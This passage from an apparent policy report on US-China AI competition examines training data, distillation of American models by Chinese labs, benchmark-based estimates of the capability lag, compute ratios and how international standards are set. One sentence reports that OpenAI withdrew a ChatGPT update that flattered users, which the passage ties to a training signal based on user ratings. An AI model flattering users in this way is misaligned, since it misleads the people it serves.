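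The argument had some support. David Yang, a Harvard economist, and colleagues traced the success of Chinese facial-recognition firms to the surveillance data the firms received when building software for local police, according to Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022). A facial-recognition system learns one task from examples of that task, and Chinese police had an enormous number of face images to supply.

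### Why raw totals mislead

In MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), Matt Sheehan replied to the general claim by comparing data to labour, which depends on skills and organisation as well as the number of workers. He treated quantity, depth, quality, diversity and access as separate dimensions of data.

China did not clearly lead even in quantity. WeChat had 1.1 billion users, nearly all Chinese, while Facebook had 2.3 billion worldwide. Chinese companies knew more about each user, because people in Chinese cities ordered meals, hired bicycles and booked appointments through their phones. The companies also had better access to footage from public cameras. American data was more accurate, more consistently stored, and covered more languages and ethnic groups. Sheehan also warned that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, could make user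 data less valuable and chips more valuable.

*Messier than Oil*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reached a similar conclusion about military AI. Commercial data transfers poorly to military tasks, so China's access to it is unlikely to give its armed forces an operational advantage. For example, according to *The Geopolitics of Data*, traffic data from civilian cars would be no use for training a self-driving tank to cross a shell-damaged battlefield. CSET considers a country ahead in an application once it has cleaned and labelled the relevant data, however much raw data its rival holds.

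### What current models learn from

Lee was describing systems that each learned one task. Today's language models learn from several very different kinds of data, and China's large population helps with only some of them.

Public text is the largest source of training data. Chinese makes up 5.2 percent of Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages, and English 43.2 percent, according to Hot Air's *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms* (2025), which adds that much of the Chinese-language web is disappearing. Chinese developers can download the English pages too, so this gap does not give American developers a large advantage. Neither country's developers are noticeably short of public text. Alibaba reported training its 2025 Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, and Meta reported more than 30 trillion for Llama 4.

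Licensed and expert-written material costs money, which favours the United States. Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a data-labelling company, in June 2025. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said Chinese developers use distillation to avoid investing in their own data pipelines. Theft can reduce the American advantage. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a major supplier of training data to American developers, and much of it could probably be used to train advanced models, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026).

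User interactions are the nearest modern equivalent of Lee's oil, and China is unlikely to have a large lead in them. The head of its National Data Administration said in August 2025 that the country was processing more than 30 trillion tokens a day. Google alone had reported 980 trillion for a recent month, or about 32 trillion a day. The two counts may cover different things, and Google's includes automatic summaries in its search engine.

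More conversations with users do not always make a model better. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, and partly blamed a new training signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Records of programming work are more useful, because a developer can check whether the code ran.

China's strongest claim to a data advantage is in robotics and manufacturing. Its factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with 34,200 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. But data from a welding arm that repeats the same programmed movement all day is of little use for training a general-purpose robot. That requires recordings of many different tasks, which have to be made deliberately. AgiBot, a Shanghai company, has published about a million recorded movements, some 3,000 hours, made with about 100 robots. In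 November 2025 Generalist AI, an American start-up, said it had 270,000 hours. These are the companies' own figures for different kinds of recording, so they do not establish an American lead, but China's factories have clearly not given it a decisive lead in this data either. They could still help later by giving Chinese firms many places to test robots and collect better recordings.

Reinforcement learning needs tasks whose results a computer can check, and environments in which a model can attempt them, such as a simulated office or a software project. DeepSeek said in December 2025 that it had generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 difficult prompts, largely automatically. Chinese developers can therefore make these tasks and environments themselves. But every attempt at a task uses compute, so a developer with more chips can get more training out of the same tasks. Sheehan's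 warning has largely come true, which weakens the case for treating data as an advantage separate from chips.

### What each government does with data

China treats data as a resource the state should help put to use. Beijing has designated it a "factor of production", like land or labour, while American policymakers see it mainly as a security matter, according to the Trivium China Podcast. The University of Virginia's *China's AI/ML Data Environment* (2025) describes how China created the National Data Administration to govern data and build a market for it. The agency said that by mid-2025 China had more than 35,000 "high-quality datasets" totalling over 400 petabytes.

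That total shows why CSET distrusts raw counts. At about four bytes a token, Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would take up roughly 0.14 petabytes. The official datasets are nearly 3,000 times larger, so most of them must be images, video, sensor readings or duplicates. Their size is a poor guide to how much they would improve a language model.

Both countries restrict data exports. Under Chinese rules from March 2024, a company generally needs a government security assessment before it sends abroad the personal data of more than a million people in a year, or any data the state classes as important. These rules can hold back Chinese developers who rent chips in Malaysia and want to train on Chinese users' data. A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 bars or restricts deals that would give China or five other countries bulk sensitive data, such as the genomes of more than 100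 Americans or the health records of more than 10,000. The rule protects Americans from espionage and profiling, but it hardly affects the text and code used to train language models.

Some Americans want the US to pool official records, as China does. *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China’s AI Strategy*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, objects that a single federal dataset would be easier to hack than many separate ones and would let officials build detailed profiles of citizens.

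Copyright law is unsettled in both countries. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought but not keep a library of pirated ones, and the company later settled for $1.5 billion. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require developers to respect intellectual property in their training data. Courts in Guangzhou and Hangzhou have held AI services liable for images of the Japanese superhero Ultraman that users generated, but neither court ruled that training on copyrighted work is itself illegal. This may make data more expensive for American developers, though they also have more money to spend on it.

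### How distillation works

Distillation gives a developer data that it would otherwise have to write, buy or generate with a strong model of its own. In the original version, which Google researchers described in 2015, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each possible answer. Training reduces the loss

L = −Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ,

where qᵢ is the teacher's probability for answer i and pᵢ is the student's. Suppose the teacher completes "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra at 90 percent, Sydney at 8 and Melbourne at 2, while the student gives 50, 30 and 20. The loss is 0.75, and it falls to its minimum of 0.38 when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A textbook would give the student only the right answer, but the teacher also shows which wrong answers are nearly plausible.

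Commercial services usually return text without the full probabilities, so an outside developer sends the teacher model many prompts and trains its own model on the written answers, much as it would on examples written by people. The most useful answers include the teacher's reasoning, because the student model can learn the steps as well as the result. American companies usually hide or summarise this reasoning to make copying harder.

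In January 2025, DeepSeek published an experiment in which it used its R1 model to produce about 800,000 examples and trained smaller models on them. A 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model trained this way solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1 itself. The same base model solved only 47 percent after large-scale reinforcement learning without R1's examples. Training on R1's output, a method called distillation, had brought the smaller model close to R1's score at low cost, but DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the model that supplied the examples would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

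Most distillation is uncontroversial. Toner notes that Google distils its larger Gemini models into cheaper ones, and academics often train on the outputs of commercial models. The dispute is about companies that covertly distil another company's models to build competing products, in breach of its terms of service.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures.

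| Accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 16 million | February |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | June |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | September |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | September |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | September |

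The first row comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which reports about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of the exchanges, and DeepSeek and Moonshot together for about 3 million. The June figure comes from a letter to US lawmakers that Lawfare describes, and the September figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

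The two Alibaba counts overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Subtracting the smaller from the larger leaves at least 122 million exchanges in the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with 0.64 million a day in the letter. Either the campaign more than tripled its pace or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and used Claude to help build reinforcement-learning environments. It accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and keeping the answers for training. If so, those companies found their users' questions most useful when a stronger model answered them. Some of the requests contained personal data and working passwords, and one came from a user handling Russian defence data.

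According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini, far fewer than Anthropic reported.

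On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). That figure is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's numbers. At only 1,000 tokens each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges alone would come to 151 billion tokens. The agencies were either using "billions" loosely or counting only part of the traffic.

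Even 151 billion tokens would be less than half a percent of what Alibaba used to train Qwen3, so distillation on this scale could not replace pre-training, but it could be very valuable in the later stages of training. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are nearly 190 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment, although many may have been duplicates or failures.

### How much distillation explains

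*US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the agencies consider distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. Toner, who leads CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, told senators in April that distillation probably gives Chinese developers some benefit but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. Toner added that Chinese researchers are innovative and that American companies also lose secrets to hackers and departing employees.

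The published numbers cannot settle this because they measure how much Chinese companies took. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that they do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. DeepSeek's experiment makes that plausible for a weak student model, but a model already close to its teacher has less to learn. A good test would be to train two copies of a Chinese model, one with the harvested answers and one without, but only the Chinese developers could run it on their own models.

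The timing also weakens the stronger claim. The largest known harvests date from the summer of 2026, more than a year after Chinese models became competitive, so they can't explain how Chinese developers first came close. Earlier campaigns that nobody measured might explain it.

ByteDance offers a rough comparison because it reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023, accepting slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If its models still keep pace with those of Alibaba and Moonshot, distillation is not essential to a Chinese developer. But ByteDance has unusually large computing resources, which could make up for the training examples it did not get from distillation.

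Critics also object to how American companies describe the practice. According to ChinAI, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert has argued that Anthropic's broad language about "distillation attacks" could hurt the American AI ecosystem. A loosely written ban could catch academics and start-ups that train on the outputs of commercial models. Toner adds that stricter monitoring will block some legitimate customers. ChinAI's author, Jeffrey Ding, doubts that Anthropic is the right company to complain, since it settled a book-piracy case for $1.5 billion. His point about consistency is fair, but it doesn't affect whether the accusations are true.

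### The American and Chinese responses

In April 2026 the White House promised to share intelligence with American developers and help them develop best practices, according to *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026). In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that this would worry Chinese developers. The State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable issued as a global warning (TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*).

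Washington has been slower to impose penalties. In June, export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation, although a House committee had approved a bill on the subject (Osmonbekov (2026), *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*). An interagency panel had by then agreed to put DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms on the Entity List, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan (2026), *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). By mid-October it had still listed no Chinese open-weight developer over distillation (Zhou (2026), *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Companies have had to do most of the practical work, and Anthropic introduced new technical safeguards that month.

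Chinese commentators mostly deny wrongdoing. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, says in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) that distillation is common throughout the industry. He attributed the accusation to "technological hegemony anxiety" and called it an attempt to block later entrants from catching up. His argument defends the technique, which Anthropic also calls legitimate, but does not answer the charge of fraudulent accounts. However, Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which Chinese developers depend. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Beijing has threatened countermeasures if Washington tries to constrain Chinese models.

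The companies' new safeguards may be having an effect. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports delays to major Chinese releases, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5. But the safeguards tightened at about the same time as the November rule on remote access, so it is unclear which of the two matters more. Moonshot, at least, expects that losing all its overseas computing power would stretch the usual six months between its major releases to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

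### Is there a closing window for data?

Distillation gives the United States a reason to act but doesn't set a deadline. Answers harvested from American models train a Chinese model to imitate them, and those answers lose much of their value once American developers release better models. A Chinese developer that wants to stay close therefore has to keep harvesting. Blocking it in 2028 would protect the models of 2028 about as well as blocking it now would protect today's. Some of the benefit lasts, because a better Chinese model can help its developer's researchers build the next one, so the harm from delay builds up gradually, as it does with smuggled chips.

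A stronger argument would need a kind of data that one country can collect early and the other cannot later copy, buy or generate. Public text doesn't qualify because both sides already have it. User interactions come closer, since a popular service can learn from its customers and attract more of them, but OpenAI's experience with ratings shows that this process can be unreliable. Anthropic grants that China has "plenty of data" and bases its case for urgency on compute.

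Robot data might eventually favour China. If recordings from Chinese factories made general-purpose robots much better, each year of robot installations would add to an advantage that American companies would struggle to copy. The closing window would then be the American chance to catch up, and export controls on chips would address only part of the problem.

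## Measuring how far Chinese models lag behind American ones

Estimates published in 2026 put Chinese models anywhere from a few weeks to nine months behind American ones. That lag is shorter than we would expect if compute largely decided which country has the best models, because American companies have at least several times as much compute.

### Turning test scores into months

Analysts can measure the lag by choosing an index of capability and counting the time between the first American and the first Chinese model to reach the same score. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and the best American models gained about one point a month from then until April 2026.

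Epoch AI finds that American developers made every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The lag ranged from four to 14 months and peaked in May 2024, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones in the first five months of 2026. This is almost a comparison of Chinese and American models, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

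The size of the lag depends on how it is measured. For each day, Epoch AI's US–China comparison takes the best Chinese score and finds the last date when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scores 149.9, level with GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. Epoch AI's method gives a lag of less than five months, because no American model scored clearly higher until Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025.

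Epoch AI's other measure suggests a longer lag. In early 2026, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The measured lag also depends on the date of the estimate. It grows by a day every day until the next strong Chinese release, so it is lowest just after one. The scores themselves are imprecise. The confidence interval for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 spans 11 points, equal to most of a year of American progress, though some of that uncertainty probably affects all models alike and cancels out in a comparison.

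### What the US government's tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, runs its own tests of Chinese models. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It used a method from school testing that estimates the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question together. The chance that model i solves task j is

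p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. CAISI then rescales ability so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as good. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI says it committed to its set of tests in advance, and two of them use non-public questions. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. CAISI has an interest in the result, because it belongs to the same department as the office that enforces export controls. Still, these precautions make its result more credible than a developer's results on benchmarks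 it chose itself.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this newer model matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cyber tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. The scores vary enormously from test to test:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 97% | 99% |
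| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing public software | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 44% | 42% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 32% | 39% |

All the models now score close to full marks in mathematics, so the two coding tests are better at separating them. The Chinese models come close to GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, so developers can tune their models to it. On PortBench, which CAISI has never published, they score little more than half as much as GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 also did no better on PortBench than DeepSeek's model had, although CAISI's overall estimate of the lag fell from eight months to six. Tuning may not fully explain the weaker PortBench results, since PortBench also requires longer independent work.

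### Narrowing in July, widening in November

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a week Chow wrote in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba had seemingly cut the American lead "from months to weeks". Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence measured a performance gap of 6 percent in June, compared with an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3 percent.

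Percentage gaps like these are a poor guide to how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 3 percent behind GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics and 44 percent behind on PortBench. As models near the top of a test's scale, the percentage gap has to shrink, even if the Chinese models take as long as before to reach each score.

Kimi K3's results depended heavily on who chose the tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) counted 35 benchmarks that Moonshot had published. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked Kimi K3 third.

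A week after the announcement, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reported a much larger gap in hacking ability. They gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

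Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports the company's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding software flaws (84.5 percent to 83.8) but trailed it at exploiting them (54.4 percent to 78.0). An independent coding test ranked GLM-5.3 second, behind Claude Fable 5, according to KrASIA. Around this time, a Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

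By November the estimates had risen. Dan Wang's essay for Freedom Frequency put the American lead at six to nine months, and Ahmed reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

| Date | Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | US and Chinese models | 7 months on average |
| January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | Closed and open-weight models | 4 months on average |
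| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US frontier | 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| July 2026 | Chow | US and Chinese models | Weeks |
| About September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Chinese open-weight and US models | 4 months |
| 12 November 2026 | Freedom Frequency | US and Chinese developers | 6–9 months |
| 27 November 2026 | Ahmed | US and Chinese models | Up to 9 months (forecast) |

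The change since the summer may be smaller than it looks. A lag of four months in mid-August grows to seven by mid-November if no better Chinese model appears, and several Chinese releases are reportedly late. A run of new Chinese models, each further behind than the last, would be much better evidence of a widening gap.

### American models that nobody outside can use

Lags measured from release dates leave out the time a company holds a finished model before releasing it. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. In December 2025 no Chinese model had yet passed o3 on Epoch AI's index, so the lag was about eight months counting from the release and a year from the announcement.

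Companies also release some models only to selected users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, one such model, scored 57 percent on CAISI's test of writing exploits, compared with 41 percent for the publicly available GPT-5.5. Chinese developers may hold models back too, but those that publish their weights seem to do so quickly. Z.ai planned to wait two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Chinese companies' best internal models therefore probably lag further behind American ones than the public figures indicate.

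### How long a lag should the compute gap produce?

A ratio of compute can be converted into time. Suppose that American compute grows g times a year and is now R times as large as China's. The United States then had China's present amount t years ago, where gᵗ = R, so

t = ln R ÷ ln g.

If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, somewhat faster than the world's stock grew in 2025, an 8-to-1 ratio of American to Chinese compute corresponds to a lag of about 21 months (ln 8 ÷ ln 3.3 = 2.08 ÷ 1.19 = 1.74 years). Counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad lowers the ratio to about 5 to 1 and the lag to 16 months.

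This arithmetic is only illustrative, because it assumes that a country's total compute alone determines how good its models are, but the mismatch is large. A seven-month lag would imply that American developers have only twice as much compute as Chinese ones. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), by a newsletter writer who follows open models, calls it "off-putting" that American companies have such a large lead in resources and still cannot pull away.

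### Why is the lag so much shorter?

Lennart Heim argues in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that a country short of compute can still train a competitive model, just as a company with few production lines can still make one flagship product. The shortage limits how many models it can train and how many customers it can serve.

Heim is right about the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. At 30 percent of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s could do that in about three weeks, and China had access to perhaps 2.8 million at the end of 2025. Chinese companies' weak sales also fit his argument. According to Epoch AI, the six leading companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although lower prices may partly explain this.

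Concentration explains how Chinese developers can compete at all, but not why they do so well with so little compute. If it were the main reason for the short lag, the largest Chinese training runs should be about as big as the American ones, but they appear to be far smaller. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-5 used about 11 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, and that xAI's Grok 4 used about 86 times as much. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which was less than seven months older.

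CSIS argues that China can gather a "critical mass" of chips for one leading developer, enough to match American clusters of 100,000 chips and perhaps several times that, but not the millions that a single model might need by 2030. Heim also expects export controls to constrain China more as training runs grow. He estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s would take 300,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, almost three times as many as Huawei's data centre at Horinger appears to run. A sudden increase in the lag once American training runs outgrew the largest Chinese clusters would support both arguments.

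**Chinese developers use more chips than they buy legally.** Counting smuggled and rented chips cuts the ratio in the earlier worked example from 11 to 1 to 5 to 1, and the predicted lag from 24 months to 16. That is a big effect, but it leaves more than half of the predicted lag unexplained. For a ratio of 2 to 1, Chinese companies would have needed over 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which is more than the top of ChinaTalk's range.

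**Distillation lets Chinese developers copy the results of American compute.** The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. This is plausible because American companies try to block requests for exploits, which leaves few good answers to copy. But a model that was simply worst at the hardest tasks would show the same pattern. GLM-5.3's score a month later also suggests that Chinese models can improve at exploits fairly quickly, whatever the source of their training data.

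The American crackdowns on distillation and rented chips came at almost the same time, but comparing ByteDance with other Chinese developers could still test both explanations. ByteDance rents many chips abroad and reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models. If it falls behind as fast as Moonshot and Alibaba in 2027, the loss of chips is probably the cause. Distillation looks more important if ByteDance keeps up while the other two fall behind. BIS could undermine this comparison by giving ByteDance licences that it denies the others.

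**Chinese developers use published ideas and train efficiently.** The formula above has an important flaw. It compares China today with the United States when it had as much compute as China has now, but Chinese developers also know everything that researchers have published since. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, and both countries learn them at once. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 3.3 × 3 = 9.9 each year, and the predicted lags fall by nearly half.

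| US-to-China compute ratio | Lag from compute alone | Lag if both countries share better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 13 to 1 (legal purchases only) | 26 months | 13 months |
| 8 to 1 (with smuggled chips and smaller Chinese designers) | 21 months | 11 months |
| 5 to 1 (with rented chips as well) | 16 months | 8 months |
| 3 to 1 (the top of ChinaTalk's range) | 11 months | 6 months |

With shared methods and rented chips, the predicted lag is about eight months, close to what CAISI found. This assumes a threefold gain, but the result is not very sensitive to that figure. A twofold gain gives ten months at 5 to 1, and a fourfold gain gives seven and a half.

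Chinese developers are also good engineers in their own right. KrASIA reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 mostly by training an existing model further on longer and more realistic software tasks. Z.ai claims a 50 percent improvement on an internal coding test, according to eWeek. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of CAISI's seven cost comparisons, though these use the developers' own prices, which could be subsidized. The evidence would be stronger if outside researchers followed a Chinese developer's published method, used no American model's answers, and got similar scores with similar compute. A lag that grew as American companies published less would also support this explanation.

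**The chip shortage may not have affected the lag yet.** Chips take months to install, and developers then need months more to train and release a model, so the models of 2026 partly reflect the compute of 2025. This delay could explain a modest further widening of the lag. But Heim's figures for 2025 already gave the United States 77 percent of the world's compute and China 12 percent, a ratio of more than 6 to 1, which the simple formula converts to a lag of about 19 months. An effect that large should have begun to show by now, unless something else was offsetting it. The delay will look more important than it does now if the lag grows steadily through 2027 even for Chinese developers that neither rent American chips nor distil American models.

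### How much compute decides

Shared methods and the American chips that Chinese companies rent abroad can together explain most of the difference between 21 months and the lag analysts observe. Distillation probably shortens the lag further, but no one has published a figure for how much.

Compute therefore helps determine who has the best models, but it does not decide this alone. The United States has far more compute than China and has produced every frontier model since 2023, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But even among American companies, more compute does not always produce a better model. Grok 4 scored lower than GPT-5 despite using more than seven times as much training compute, by Epoch AI's rough estimates.

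Extra compute also extends the lead by less than the size of the gap suggests. If both countries share better methods, as in the table, each doubling of the American compute advantage adds less than four months. Anthropic's goal is a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would then require an advantage of about 10 to 1 for 12 months and nearly 100 to 1 for 24. Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement of export controls on chips to produce an advantage of 12 to 1 in 2027, enough for a lead of about 13 months. For a much longer lead, American companies would also have to keep their best methods from spreading, which those controls do not do.

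## Judging who sets technical standards and what that is worth

The fourth premise of the closing-window argument includes the claim that whoever leads in AI will set the rules and standards. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (Antonio-Vila, 2025) quotes Ylli Bajraktari, who heads the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, as saying in May 2025 that whoever comes first "will set the rules of the road". The leader cannot set formal standards alone, because other countries can vote them down or ignore them. De facto standards do tend to come from whoever is ahead, but some last for decades and others for only a year or two.

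### From proposal to vote

The main committee for AI standards is SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly. Its members are national standards bodies, with one vote per country. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 participating members and 26 observers. By September 2025 the committee had published 40 standards and had 61 projects under way.

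A standard usually begins as a proposal from one country's standards body. Under the 2026 ISO/IEC rules, two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve it, and at least five must supply experts to write the draft. ISO says these experts act independently and not as national delegates, but many work for companies that would gain from particular wording.

The draft then goes to the members for comment until the committee's chair judges that they have reached a consensus. Consensus need not mean unanimity, so one objecting country cannot hold up a draft for ever. Finally, the national bodies have 12 weeks to vote, with a further six-week vote if the text changes. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If all 49 participating members voted and nobody else did, defeating a draft would take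 13 votes against.

Companies can join the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, as Sector Members alongside governments, which are Member States. According to ITU's *Standards approval*, the vast majority of its standards take a fast track. Once a study group considers a draft mature, the ITU posts it online for four weeks, and it becomes a standard if nobody makes a substantive comment. Otherwise, experts revise the draft and, if comments persist, send it back to the study group. According to Mueller and Yoo's *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda?* (2023), a study of China's role in internet standards, even one company can normally prevent approval at that stage.

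At the ITU, only governments decide on draft standards with policy or regulatory implications. At least 70 percent of the governments that reply must give their support before a study group can consider approving such a draft, and the group can approve it only if no government at the meeting opposes it (ITU, 2024).

| | ISO/IEC | ITU fast track | ITU traditional track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | National standards bodies | Governments and companies | Governments |
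| Support needed | Two-thirds of participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | No unresolved objection | 70 percent of replies, then no opposition |
| Can one country block? | No | Usually | Yes |

The ITU can send a deadlocked draft to its full assembly, which may decide by simple majority. Mueller and Yoo report that this rarely happens and almost always concerns economic matters such as tariffs. The ITU's procedures therefore make it much easier for a country to block a rival's standard than to impose its own.

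### How a standard benefits its sponsor

If nobody can follow a standard without using a company's patents, the company can earn royalties from its competitors. ISO/IEC asks the holders of such patents to license them to anyone on "reasonable and non-discriminatory terms", so the company cannot easily shut those competitors out.

The sponsor also saves the cost of switching. If a standard resembles what one company already makes, that company can start selling immediately while its rivals redesign their products.

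Regulators and large buyers can turn a voluntary standard into a requirement. World Trade Organization rules tell governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, and Mueller and Yoo explain that regulations based on an ITU standard are generally presumed to comply with those rules.

This last route matters most for the standards SC 42 has written so far. Its 2025 publications cover topics such as impact assessments, explaining a model's behaviour, and auditors' competence. They mostly describe how an organisation should manage AI, so patent holders have little to charge for. A government that required such an impact assessment would burden Alibaba and Google alike.

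### Three Chinese bids

Polar codes are the best-known Chinese success, although a Turkish professor, Erdal Arıkan, invented them. They add extra bits to a radio signal so that a phone can correct errors in what it receives. Huawei backed them for 5G, while Qualcomm, the American chip designer, favoured an older method known as LDPC. The decision fell to 3GPP, the partnership that writes specifications for mobile networks, where companies do most of the work. In late 2016 it chose LDPC for the channels that carry users' data and polar codes for the control channels, which carry short instructions between the phone and the network.

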